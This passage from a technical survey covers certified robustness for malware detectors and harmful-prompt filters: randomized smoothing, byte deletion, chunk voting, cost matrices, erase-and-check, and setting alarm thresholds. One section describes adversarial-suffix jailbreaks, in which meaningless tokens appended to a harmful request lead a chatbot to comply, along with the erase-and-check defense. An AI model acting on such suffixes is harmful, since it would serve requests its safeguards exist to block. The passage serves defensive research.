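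An attacker who changes $x$ by $\delta$ shifts the cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. Many base detectors would flag a share $p(x)$ of the original cloud, and the certificate must hold even for the one that flags the smallest share of the shifted cloud. By an argument similar to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, that detector has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$.

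Along the direction of $\delta$, and in units of $\sigma$, the noise follows the standard normal distribution. Let $\Phi$ be its cumulative distribution function. The worst detector flags every copy up to the point $\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$ on this scale, and the attack moves the cloud $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$ units towards that point. For any base detector, therefore,

$$p(x+\delta) \ge \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p(x)) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

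The right-hand side stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$, which gives the standard radius. But the inequality holds whatever the alarm rule is. If the detector flags $x$ whenever $p(x) > \eta$, the right-hand side only has to stay above $\eta$, and the radius becomes

$$r(x) = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p(x)) - \Phi^{-1}(\eta)\right).$$

The same reasoning for a benign verdict gives $\sigma(\Phi^{-1}(\eta) - \Phi^{-1}(p(x)))$. The table uses $\sigma = 0.5$ and two inputs that the detector classifies with equal confidence, a harmful one with $p = 0.9$ and a benign one with $p = 0.1$.

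| Share of votes needed for an alarm, $\eta$ | Radius of the harmful input | Radius of the benign input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 1.06 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 0 |

The two radii always add up to 1.28, so changing the threshold only shifts protection from one class to the other. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 adds 0.26 to the radius of every input already flagged. The detector then also flags every input with $p$ between 0.3 and 0.5, which catches some malware it previously missed and adds some false alarms.

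This is the formula $(g(x)+\tau)/L$ from the first section, with $g(x) = \Phi^{-1}(p(x))$ and $\tau = -\Phi^{-1}(\eta)$. Cohen and colleagues note that this score can change by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of change in the input, so $L = 1/\sigma$. Smoothing gains nothing else from dropping the benign half of the guarantee, because its bound on the vote is equally easy to compute in both directions.

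### What sampling does to the certificate

Because nobody can compute $p(x)$ exactly for a neural network, the builder classifies $n$ noisy copies of $x$ and uses a lower confidence bound on $p(x)$. The certificate therefore holds only with a chosen probability, such as 99.9 per cent. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if the base detector flags every copy, the exact 99.9 per cent lower bound is $0.001^{1/n}$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.5$, this caps the radius at 0.75 for 100 copies, 1.23 for 1,000 and about 1.9 for 100,000.

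The certificate concerns the exact value of $p$, but the running detector acts on a sampled vote. Suppose an altered file sits near the edge of the certified ball, with $p = 0.51$ and $\eta = 0.5$. With 1,000 copies, the sampled vote falls below one half about 26 per cent of the time, so an attacker who can submit the same file ten times will probably get it through at least once. A one-sided detector can remedy this by treating an inconclusive vote as an alarm, so that it passes a file only when the votes show with high confidence that $p$ is below $\eta$. This raises some extra false alarms.

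### Deleting bytes at random

Gaussian noise and $\ell_2$ balls are poorly suited to a program's raw bytes. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) replaces the noise with random deletion. For each copy of the file, it deletes each byte independently with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, typically above 90 per cent, and the base detector classifies the remaining bytes.

Let $\mu$ be the share of the original file's shortened copies that the base detector flags. If an attacker inserts $r$ bytes, the random deletion removes all of them with probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, and what remains is then distributed exactly like a shortened copy of the original. The base detector therefore flags at least a share $\mu\, p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$ of the altered file's shortened copies. With $\mu = 0.9$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.995$, the share after 100 insertions is at least 0.545, still a majority.

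Overwriting is harder to withstand. The two files produce matching copies only when the deletion removes all $r$ altered positions, so the share could drop by as much as $1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. Huang and colleagues prove that this weaker bound covers any mix of $r$ insertions, deletions and overwrites. If the detector raises an alarm above a share $\eta$, the certified edit distance is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1 + \eta - \mu)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor.$$

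The method has had adjustable thresholds from the start, so a builder can favour the malicious class. The next table applies the method's formulas to a malicious file with 90 per cent of votes for "malware" and a benign one with 90 per cent for "benign", at a deletion rate of 99.5 per cent. The numbers are in bytes.

| What the attacker does | Malicious file, $\eta = 0.5$ | Malicious file, $\eta = 0.3$ | Benign file, $\eta = 0.3$ |
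|---|---|---|---|
| Any mix of edits | 101 | 182 | 44 |
| Only inserts | 117 | 219 | 50 |
| Only deletes | 321 | 388 | 219 |

The experiments used MalConv, a network that reads raw bytes, as the base detector. On one collection of Windows programs, the smoothed detector reached a median radius of 137 bytes with 96.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 98.9 per cent for ordinary MalConv. Certified accuracy over both classes was 91 per cent at a radius of 128 bytes. On a second collection, accuracy fell from 98.9 to 86.9 per cent at a deletion rate that gave a median radius of only 68 bytes.

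The median of 137 bytes is almost the most that the formula allows. At $\eta = 0.5$ and a deletion rate of 99.5 per cent, even a unanimous vote certifies only 138 bytes. So the base detector was already confident about most files, and a better one could hardly have increased the median. Lowering the threshold could increase it, and with unequal thresholds the median radius for malware rose to as much as 582 bytes with no change in accuracy. The formula implies that the detector then needed at most about 5.4 per cent of the votes to raise an alarm, which leaves benign files with a radius of 11 bytes at best. This is the clearest published example of a symmetric method being improved for one class with little visible harm, although accuracy on unaltered files doesn't show how many benign files ended up close to triggering an alarm.

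Whether a few hundred bytes is enough depends on the attack. When Huang and colleagues ran a widely used set of hand-written malware patterns, 83 per cent of matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so small edits can matter. But the 137 bytes were typically 0.06 per cent of the file, and many published attacks add thousands of bytes.

### Voting by chunks

Attackers usually put their added content in a few places. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that exploits this. It cuts the file into chunks of, say, 512 bytes, classifies each chunk separately and takes the majority verdict. Detection involves no randomness, so the certificate holds with certainty.

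Suppose 70 of a file's 100 chunks vote "malware" and 30 vote "benign", a lead of 40. Overwriting a chunk can turn a malware vote into a benign one, which narrows the lead by two, so malware still wins by at least 51 to 49 after 19 chunks are overwritten. Appending a chunk adds at most one benign vote, so malware still wins by at least 70 to 69 after 39 are appended. Gibert and colleagues count a tie as malware, which raises the limits to 20 overwritten chunks or 40 appended ones.

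A continuous block of $b$ bytes can touch at most

$$\Delta = \left\lceil \frac{b}{z} \right\rceil + 1$$

chunks of size $z$. If $n_m$ chunks vote "malware" and $n_b$ vote "benign", the certificate requires $n_m \ge n_b + 2\Delta$ for an overwritten block and $n_m \ge n_b + \Delta$ for an added one. With 512-byte chunks, the example file is certified against overwriting any block of up to 9,728 bytes or appending up to 19,968. Scattered edits are a different matter, since 21 single-byte overwrites in 21 different chunks could already cause a miss. Random deletion copes better with those.

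Inserting content in the middle of a file would shift all the later bytes into different chunks. To prevent this, Gibert and colleagues first pad the file's header and each of its sections to a whole number of chunks. Content inserted between sections or at the end of one then leaves the other chunks unchanged. The guarantee does not cover insertions inside a section's existing code.

They trained on Windows programs of up to one megabyte and tested on more recent ones. With MalConv and 512-byte chunks, accuracy on unaltered files was 96.1 per cent, about one point below ordinary MalConv. This is the percentage of test files with a correct and certified verdict:

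| Size of the change, relative to the file | Overwritten block | Added block |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.4% | 95.8% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 88.2% | 93.7% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 90% | – | 43.1% |
| 100% | – | 0% |

They also attacked 500 malicious files. Each cell gives the percentage of altered files that the detector still caught.

| What the attack adds | Ordinary MalConv | Random deletion | Chunk voting | Chunk voting, certified |
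|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 bytes after the header | 35.6% | 77.2% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Ten sections from benign programs | 26.2% | 91.8% | 96.2% | 93.4% |
| Content in enlarged gaps between sections | 22.2% | 68.6% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| All of these and more, combined | 33.0% | 66.0% | 85.2% | 81.6% |

The table's column for random deletion shows little about the method as its designers used it. Gibert and colleagues deleted 3 per cent of the bytes, whereas Huang and colleagues deleted between 90 and 99.9 per cent. At 3 per cent, the certified radius is zero even for a unanimous vote. The advantage over ordinary networks also varies. MalConvGCT, a newer network, caught 81 per cent of the files in the combined attack with no defence and 83 per cent with chunk voting.

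Saha and colleagues developed a similar detector, DRSM, in 2023, also using MalConv. Huang and colleagues object that DRSM assumes inputs of a fixed length and covers only overwritten patches, while many published attacks insert or move content. The padding step partly addresses this objection.

An attacker who appends as much content as the original file contains can outvote any majority. Gibert and colleagues confirmed that detection drops sharply at that point. With a one-sided rule that raises an alarm when 30 per cent of the chunks are voted malware, the example file withstands 40 overwritten or 133 appended chunks. A builder could also require a fixed number of malware votes, such as 30, however long the file is. Appending chunks can't remove malware votes, except possibly the last original chunk's, so the detector becomes almost monotone and withstands additions of any length. But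 long benign files have more chunks and therefore more chances of a false alarm.

### Dropping groups of features

Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, apply voting to extracted features. They divide the 2,381 EMBER features of a Windows program into groups of about 50. They then make 50 copies of the input, drop 20 per cent of the groups from each copy, and add Gaussian noise to 10 per cent of the remaining features. A tree ensemble classifies each copy, and the majority vote decides the label.

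The smoothed detector caught 99.87 per cent of unaltered malware, slightly more than the ordinary one. Altering the malware with a tool that rewrites a program's code without changing what it does hardly affected either detector, and the ordinary one still caught 99.80 per cent. A difference appeared only when the extracted features were also corrupted at random. With 40 per cent of the groups corrupted, the ordinary detector caught 84.1 per cent and the smoothed one 99.6 per cent. The smoothed detector had trained on similar corruption, so the result shows tolerance of random damage. An attacker who knows the detector would choose the changes deliberately, and the experiments include no such attacker.

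Giri and colleagues also report a certified radius for each file, using the formula $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. That formula requires Gaussian noise on every feature, but here each feature keeps its exact value in 72 per cent of the copies. Consider a base detector that flags a file when one particular feature exceeds 0.5, and a malicious file whose value is 0.501. About 76 per cent of the copies vote "malware", and with their noise level of 0.3 the formula gives a radius of 0.21 before any allowance for sampling error. Lowering the feature by 0.002 flips every copy in which it is intact, so only about 4 per cent of the copies still vote "malware". The radii are therefore not valid certificates, although a proof designed for dropped groups might provide valid ones.

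### Certifying only the expensive errors

With more than two classes, a builder can state which mistakes matter in a cost matrix. The entry $C_{jk}$ is the cost of classifying an input from class $j$ as class $k$, and zero means that nobody minds. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, adapt the Gaussian radius to such a matrix. The standard radius compares the votes for the winning class with those for the runner-up. Theirs compares the winner with the most popular class that would be an expensive mistake:

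$$r_{\text{cost}}(x) = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{top}}) - \Phi^{-1}\Big(\max_{k:\,C_{yk}>0} p_k\Big)\right),$$

where $y$ is the true class.

Suppose a scanner distinguishes ransomware, spyware and benign files. A ransomware file gets 50 per cent of the votes for ransomware, 40 per cent for spyware and 10 per cent for benign. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the standard radius is only 0.06, because a small change could give spyware the most votes. If only "benign" is a serious mistake, the radius is 0.32. If the scanner only needs to detect malware, merging ransomware and spyware into one class gives that class 90 per cent of the votes and increases the radius to 0.64.

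With only two classes, the runner-up is always the harmful mistake, and Xin and colleagues prove that their certified radius then equals the standard one. A cost matrix can still affect training. Their method estimates each image's certified radius and adds a penalty when a correctly classified image falls short of a target radius, which the builder can set higher for images whose misclassification would do more harm.

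They tested this on CIFAR-10 with one sensitive class, for which any misclassification was costly. Compared with standard noise training, the new method raised the share of that class certified at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 from 22.3 to 54.8 per cent, and overall accuracy from 65.4 to 67.5 per cent. Giving the sensitive class more weight in standard training achieved much of the same gain in certification, raising the share to 50.6 per cent, but lowered overall accuracy by about one point. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, this reweighting raised the certified share from 64.6 to 73.3 per cent but lowered accuracy from 80.3 to 74.6 per cent. The new method reached 81.1 per cent with an accuracy of 79.6 per cent.

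The test closest to a harmful-or-harmless detector used photographs of skin lesions, with calling a malignant lesion benign weighted ten times as heavily as the reverse. The new method certified 34.4 per cent of the cost-sensitive images, compared with 11.8 per cent for standard noise training. It detected only 41.3 per cent of malignant lesions, though this was up from 15 per cent. Because there were only two classes, all of the improvement came from training.

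Zhang and Evans published certificates for cost matrices in 2019. Their method, which is related to bound propagation, doesn't scale to large images. Xin and colleagues compared it with the newer method on CIFAR-10, with a single expensive mistake. The two methods certified similar shares, 92.4 and 93.5 per cent, but the older one had an accuracy of 61.2 per cent and the newer one 80.9 per cent.

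### Erasing parts of a prompt

A filter that screens requests to a chatbot faces additive attacks too. In 2023, researchers showed that adding about 20 meaningless tokens (words or word fragments) after a harmful request could often get a chatbot to comply. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a defense against such attacks called erase-and-check, which runs a safety filter on the prompt and on shortened versions of it, and raises an alarm if the filter flags any of them.

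To protect against up to $d$ tokens added to the end of a prompt, erase-and-check erases 1, 2, and so on up to $d$ tokens from the end. If an attacker added 12 tokens, the version with 12 tokens erased is the original request. So if the filter flags the original, erase-and-check also flags the altered prompt, whatever tokens were added. The certified accuracy is therefore the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts, which was 92 per cent for Llama 2, a general language model from Meta, and 100 per cent for DistilBERT, a small classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task.

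Erase-and-check raises an alarm if it flags even one version of the prompt, which is the most one-sided voting rule possible. It would be useless for certifying benign prompts. Kumar and colleagues accept this on the usual argument that attackers have no incentive to make benign prompts look harmful, but the attacks on other people's requests described earlier contradict that argument. Erase-and-check makes such attacks easier, since the attacker needs only one shortened version to look harmful.

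Each extra version checked also adds a chance of a false alarm. The number of versions depends on where the attacker can add tokens. If the attacker can add up to 20 tokens at the end, there are 21 versions to check. If the attacker can insert up to six tokens anywhere in a prompt that ends up 30 tokens long, there are 768,212. Suppose the filter wrongly flagged each version of a safe prompt with an independent probability of 0.1 per cent. Then 21 checks would cause a false alarm on 2 per cent of safe prompts, and the 4,526 checks needed for up to three tokens inserted anywhere in the same 30-token prompt would cause one on 99 per cent.

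Real errors are far from independent, and the measured rates were much better. Llama 2 passed at least 97 per cent of safe prompts when the method erased up to 30 tokens from the end, but its accuracy fell faster when the added tokens could be elsewhere. DistilBERT had also trained on shortened safe prompts, and it held up well:

| Where the attacker can add tokens | Limit | Safe prompts passed | Seconds per prompt |
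|---|---|---|---|
| One block anywhere | 30 tokens | 98.3% | 0.30 |
| Scattered anywhere | 2 tokens | 100% | 0.32 |
| Scattered anywhere | 4 tokens | 100% | 4.59 |
| Scattered anywhere | 6 tokens | 99.2% | 28.11 |

The percentages for safe prompts and the 100 per cent for harmful prompts each come from 120 examples, so 98.3 per cent on safe prompts means two false alarms. ChatGPT wrote the safe prompts, which may be easier to recognise than the borderline questions that real users ask. Both filters are now old, but the guarantee applies to any newer filter too. The newer filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts becomes its certified accuracy.

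Kumar and colleagues also tried variants that need less computation but give no certificate. When no tokens were erased, an attack with 12 added tokens reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero. Checking a random 30 per cent of the shortened prompts brought the rate back above 90 per cent against attacks of up to 20 tokens, and took 0.03 seconds per prompt.

Erase-and-check's guarantee doesn't cover paraphrases or additions longer than the limit. Later work tries to cover more. Kezins and colleagues, for example, drew boxes around a filter's internal representations. But every change permitted in erase-and-check produces a real prompt.

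### Refusing every altered input within a budget

The tampering detector that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026 checks the input as it arrives, without the original that the attacker altered. Suppose an attacker moves $x$ by at most $\epsilon$ and changes the classifier's answer. The certified radius at the altered input is then at most $\epsilon$, because $x$ lies within that distance and gets a different answer. A system that refuses every input with a certified radius of $\epsilon$ or less therefore refuses every successful attack of size at most $\epsilon$.

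For a spam filter, only benign verdicts need this check, and refusing a message amounts to flagging it. If the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the input, a benign verdict has a certified radius of $\epsilon$ or less when $g(x) + \tau$ lies between $-L\epsilon$ and 0. Flagging those messages too has the same effect as raising $\tau$ by $L\epsilon$. With two classes, certified detection is therefore equivalent to lowering the alarm threshold, and it produces the same false alarms.

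That drawback is large in the experiments, which used small colour images. The first column of results is for SortNet, which has a known Lipschitz constant. The other two are for VGG16, an ordinary network without a useful Lipschitz constant.

| Budget $\epsilon$ ($\ell_2$) | SortNet: clean images refused | VGG16: clean images refused | VGG16: attacks refused with a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
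| 0.1 | 10.5% | 29.9% | 75.0% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 93.6% | 78.8% |

Both networks refused all the attacks tested within these budgets, but only SortNet's refusals are fully guaranteed. For VGG16, Zhang and colleagues estimate a local Lipschitz constant from the input and a slightly altered copy. A refusal is certified if the estimate is large enough, and checking that requires the original image. Researchers have the originals and can calculate the share of certified refusals afterwards, but a filter in use doesn't have them, so it can't identify which of its refusals are certified.

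The trade-off improves for models that leave wider margins around clean inputs. After VGG16 was trained on attacked images, it refused 32.2 per cent of clean images at a budget of 0.5, down from 93.6 per cent, and still refused at least 99 per cent of attacks. On larger photographs, a newer network refused 3.6 per cent of clean images at a budget of 0.1. That rate would still be far too high for a mail provider, but it might be acceptable where a person can review each refusal.

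### Cost, randomness and coverage

The methods differ most in which changes they cover, and the running cost follows largely from that choice.

| Method | Changes covered | Is the guarantee certain? | Model runs per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian smoothing, with or without a cost matrix | $\ell_2$ ball around the features | no, it holds with a chosen probability | hundreds to tens of thousands |
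| Random deletion | a limited number of byte edits anywhere | no, it holds with a chosen probability | about a thousand, on much shorter files |
| Chunk voting | a limited number of overwritten or added blocks | yes | one per chunk |
| Erase-and-check | a limited number of added tokens | yes, if the filter isn't random | from about 20 to hundreds of thousands |
| Certified detection with a known Lipschitz constant | $\ell_2$ ball around the features | yes | one |

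Chunk voting takes little compute because the chunks together are no longer than the file. In tests by Gibert and colleagues, it took 0.05 seconds per file on an ordinary processor, compared with 0.01 seconds for plain MalConv and 1.4 seconds for random deletion with 100 copies.

A builder can run several of these detectors and raise an alarm if any of them does, as Incer and colleagues did with two. This preserves every certificate for a harmful file, but not the certificates for benign files. Chunk voting and random deletion complement each other because the first covers long blocks and the second covers scattered edits, though an attack that exceeds both limits at once could still succeed.

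## Setting the alarm threshold and reporting the guarantee

The builder of a feature-convex, monotone or voting detector must choose the score, or the share of votes, that raises an alarm. This choice trades certified accuracy against false alarms, so a published guarantee has to give both at the same threshold.

### The certified-accuracy surface

Pfrommer and colleagues describe the trade-off with two functions of the threshold shift $\tau$. The clean accuracy $\alpha_2(\tau)$ is the share of benign test inputs that the detector passes, and $\Gamma(r,\tau)$ is the certified accuracy on harmful test inputs at radius $r$. The value $\Gamma(0,\tau)$ is the ordinary detection rate.

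Engineers usually show the tradeoff between detection and false alarms with an ROC curve, which plots one rate against the other as the threshold changes. The certified-accuracy surface adds the radius $r$ as a third dimension. At $r = 0$, the surface contains the same information as the ROC curve. Each larger $r$ gives a lower curve, which counts only the malware that the detector would still catch after any change smaller than $r$.

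The surface takes little computation for a feature-convex detector. The radius theorem gives a radius of $(g + \tau)/s$, where the steepness $s$ is the feature map's Lipschitz constant times the gradient norm. Only the numerator depends on $\tau$. In a model without a feature map, a file with a score of 6 and a gradient norm of 2 has a radius of 3 at $\tau = 0$ and 2 at $\tau = -2$. The builder can store each file's score and steepness and use them to calculate the radius for any threshold.

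Suppose a test set has five malicious files and five benign files. The malicious files have scores of 6, 4, 3, 1 and $-1$, and their respective steepness values are 2, 1, 3, 0.5 and 1. The benign files have scores of $-5$, $-3$, $-2.5$, $-1$ and 0.5.

| $\tau$ | Benign files passed, $\alpha_2$ | Malware caught, $\Gamma(0,\tau)$ | $\Gamma(1,\tau)$ | $\Gamma(2,\tau)$ | $\Gamma(3,\tau)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
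| $-2$ | 100% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% |

Moving $\tau$ from 0 to $-2$ removes the only false alarm but halves the share of malware certified at radius 1. The malware file with a score of 1 has a certified radius of 2 at $\tau = 0$, but the detector misses it at $\tau = -2$.

Pfrommer and colleagues consider the surface too computationally demanding for conventional methods. A tool such as $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN gives a yes-or-no result for one radius and one threshold, so it has to run again for each pair. For smoothing, they varied the base network's threshold, which changes the votes. A builder who instead varies the required share of votes $\eta$ can reuse the stored votes and get the surface with little extra computation.

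### Why equal accuracy is a poor basis for comparison

To compare methods, Pfrommer and colleagues set each one's threshold where the two classes have equal clean accuracy, which is $\tau = 0$ in the example. This reduces each surface to a single curve, but it doesn't give the methods equal false-alarm rates. If one method has 99 per cent clean accuracy on both classes and another has 95, the second raises five times as many false alarms.

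The ranking can also reverse at the thresholds people use in practice. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulate two detectors that each read a single number. For benign inputs, both numbers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For harmful inputs, both are normal with mean 1, but the variance is 1 for detector A and 6 for detector B. If each detector's threshold makes it equally accurate on benign and harmful inputs, A is right 69 per cent of the time and B 61 per cent. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, A catches 9 per cent of harmful inputs and B catches 29 per cent.

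Balanced thresholds also make the radii look larger than they would at a threshold with fewer false alarms. Moving to such a threshold subtracts the same amount from the numerator of every file's radius. Each radius shrinks by that amount divided by the file's steepness, so the least steep files lose the most.

### A million files a day

Suppose a scanner checks a million files a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. With 95 per cent accuracy on both classes, it catches 950 malicious files and raises 49,950 false alarms, so fewer than 2 in 100 alarms are real. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, it would raise 999 false alarms, and 44 per cent of its alarms would be real even if it caught only 80 per cent of the malware.

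Malware is more common on some networks. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (Nguyen, Raff and colleagues, 2021) cites a ratio of 80 benign files to each malicious one. At that ratio, the scanner with 95 per cent accuracy would catch about 11,700 malicious files and raise about 49,400 false alarms.

There is no agreed limit. Nguyen and colleagues say that production systems need a rate of 0.1 per cent at most and preferably 0.001 per cent, while the published studies they list go as low as 0.00002 per cent. Other figures vary with who handles the alarms:

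- *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015) took a range of 0.1 to 1 per cent from antivirus vendors' own rates. At 0.5 per cent, its detector caught 72 per cent of malware, or 89 per cent with an expert reviewing about 80 files a day.
- *Transferable Cost-Aware Security Policy Implementation for Malware Detection Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used 5 per cent, arguing that organisations choose a rate at which their experts can analyse every alert. On a million files, that would take a very large team.
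- *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (2022) reports interviews about scanning a public repository of Python software. The interviewees wanted a rate of effectively zero, even though maintainers prefer to review packages by hand before removing them.

Among recent benchmarks, EMBER2024 gives its main detection figure at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Herzog and colleagues compare Android detectors mainly by F1 score, which doesn't fix a false-alarm rate and also depends on how common malware is. In their test period, malware made up 9.5 per cent of apps. At that share, if MalSets' F1 score of 38.4 came from equal precision and recall, the detector would flag about 6.5 per cent of benign apps.

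A detector's catch rate at a false-alarm limit of 1 per cent is a poor guide to its catch rate at lower limits. Nguyen and colleagues tested two kinds of model on Windows programs released by the security company Sophos, averaging five copies of each. The table gives their catch rates at four target false-alarm rates and applies the neural networks' results to the stream of a million files.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Caught by neural networks | Share of the networks' alarms that are real | Caught by tree ensembles |
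|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 97.8% | 9% | 80.6% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 94.4% | 49% | 52.6% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90.2% | 90% | 23.0% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 80.2% | 99% | 9.9% |

These models date from 2020 and have no certificates. But certified accuracy can't exceed the catch rate at the same threshold, so a certificate for the tree ensembles could cover at most 10 per cent of the malware in the last row.

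Averaging the scores of five networks raised the share of malware caught from about 69 per cent to 80 per cent, at a false-alarm rate of 0.001 per cent. Builders of certified detectors can also average scores, because an average of convex scores is convex and an average of monotone scores is monotone. Nguyen and colleagues gained a little more by adjusting each file's score according to the models' uncertainty, but that adjustment generally isn't convex or monotone, so it would void the certificate.

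### Bounding the false-alarm rate

Neyman-Pearson classification, named after two statisticians, sets an upper limit on one kind of error and minimises the other. For a certified detector with a false-alarm limit $q$, the problem becomes

$$\max_\tau\; \Gamma(r,\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 1 - \alpha_2(\tau) \le q.$$

Since $\Gamma$ never falls as $\tau$ rises, the solution is the largest $\tau$ that meets the limit. The alternative is to assign each error a cost and minimise the total. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for classes of unequal size, points out that this requires knowing the costs and does not explicitly control the error rate.

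A fixed low false-alarm rate is the better basis for setting the threshold of any detector that blocks files or sends them to an analyst. The tree ensembles in the table catch only 80.6 per cent of malware at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, so guaranteeing that a scanner catches 95 per cent would produce too many false alarms for its users. A low false-alarm rate matters less for a detector like Chrome's old phishing model, where an alarm only triggered a second check. In their medical example, Tong and colleagues limit misses instead, because overlooking a cancer is worse than worrying a healthy patient.

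The builder can't observe the true false-alarm rate, only the rate on a sample. Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets and, for each one, chose the lowest threshold that kept the sample's rate at or below 5 per cent. The true rate exceeded 5 per cent about half the time, and cross-validation did no better.

They therefore set aside $n$ benign inputs that play no part in training, sort their scores from lowest to highest, and use the $k$-th as the threshold. The probability that the true rate exceeds $q$ is then at most

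$$\sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} (1-q)^j q^{\,n-j}.$$

The builder picks the smallest $k$ that brings this sum down to an acceptable risk $\delta$, such as 5 per cent. Even the strictest choice, a threshold equal to the highest benign score, works only if $(1-q)^n \le \delta$, which means

$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-q)}.$$

With $\delta$ at 5 per cent, a false-alarm limit of 5 per cent requires 59 benign files, a limit of 0.1 per cent requires 2,995, and a limit of 0.001 per cent requires 299,572. Larger samples allow a less cautious threshold. For a limit of 0.1 per cent, a builder can accept 4 false alarms among 10,000 benign files, or 83 among 100,000.

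Nguyen and colleagues recommend still larger samples for measuring the catch rate. They consider the result unreliable if the number of test files times the desired rate is below 100, so a rate of 0.1 per cent needs at least 100,000 files and a rate of 0.001 per cent needs at least 10 million. Their test set had 4.2 million files, so by this rule the last row of the table is a rough estimate.

They also found that earlier malware studies either chose the threshold on the test data or didn't say how they chose it. Choosing it on separate data changed some catch rates by more than 30 per cent of their value. Even a threshold chosen on separate data can miss its target false-alarm rate. For the tree ensembles, the target was 0.1 per cent but the rate on the test set was 0.149 per cent, which would add almost 500 false alarms a day to the expected 999. Pfrommer and colleagues balanced their smoothing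 methods on the test set, which is tolerable for comparing methods but not for giving users a guarantee.

Certified accuracy is also an estimate. Tong and colleagues draw a band around the ROC curve that, for each limit $q$, contains the catch rate with high probability. A builder can draw the same band for certified accuracy at a fixed radius $r$ by first subtracting $r$ times the steepness from each malicious file's score.

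### What the figure means for a working scanner

Suppose a scanner with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent catches 90 per cent of malicious test files and certifies 70 per cent at radius $r$. If tomorrow's 1,000 malicious files resemble the test files, about 100 will get through even if no attacker alters a file. If every attacker makes the most damaging change smaller than $r$, at most about 300 will get through.

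None of this shows that a particular passed file is safe, because a benign verdict has no certificate. If the scanner misses 300 malicious files, about 1 in 3,300 passed files would be malicious. That share is low mostly because malware is rare. On a network under heavy attack, a much larger share of the files the same scanner passes would be malicious.

The certificate of a flagged file is more useful, because an attacker reusing the file must change it by at least the certified radius to evade detection. An analyst could take a small radius as a sign that the file also needs a hand-written signature.

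The result also depends on which malware is in the test set. Researchers can label a file as malicious only after someone has recognised it, so collections tend to lack the malware that is hardest to detect. The EMBER2024 challenge files, which every scanner on VirusTotal missed at first, are therefore a good supplement.

Evasion rates can also mislead. Herzog and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it hides malware that the detector had flagged, so a detector that catches very little can still have an evasion rate of zero. In one of their comparisons, the detector RAMDA flagged 466 malicious apps before any attack and DeepDrebin flagged 109. The strongest attack hid 307 of the apps RAMDA had flagged and all of those DeepDrebin had flagged, so RAMDA still caught more apps under attack (159) than DeepDrebin caught without one.

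### Uncertain certificates and faulty certifiers

If each smoothing certificate holds with a probability of 99.9 per cent, up to 10 in 10,000 could be wrong on average. A builder who wants all 10,000 to hold at once with 99.9 per cent probability can allow each one an error probability of 1 in 10 million. With 100,000 noisy copies and $\sigma = 0.5$, this stricter limit reduces the largest possible radius only slightly, from about 1.9 to 1.8.

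Errors in the code can do far more damage. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) examined a published program that certifies networks from their Lipschitz constants. The program miscalculated the constant when a layer had very small weights. Tobler and colleagues rescaled two layers of an ordinary digit classifier, leaving its answers essentially unchanged. The program then certified that the network classified 98.42 per cent of 10,000 test images correctly and robustly at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.58. They found successful attacks within that radius on 8,682 of the certified images.

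The program also certified, at every radius, any output in which all classes had equal scores, although a tiny change can break such a tie. Rounding errors could make it compute a Lipschitz constant of zero, which implies that no change to the input can affect the output.

The design was also weak because the program estimated the constant with a standard method that approaches the true value from below. If the true constant is 2 and the estimate is 1.9, a score of 6 gets a radius of 3.16 instead of 3.

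Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement that approaches the constant from above and calculates with exact fractions, and used a program verifier to prove the code correct. On a robustly trained digit classifier, it certified 95.74 per cent of test images at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76 per cent for the old program, so soundness barely reduced the share certified. Computing the constants took 20 minutes for a network that classifies clothes and hours for one that classifies small colour photographs. After that, each certificate took about 8 milliseconds. The replacement handles only simple ReLU networks without bias terms, and some rounding issues remain.

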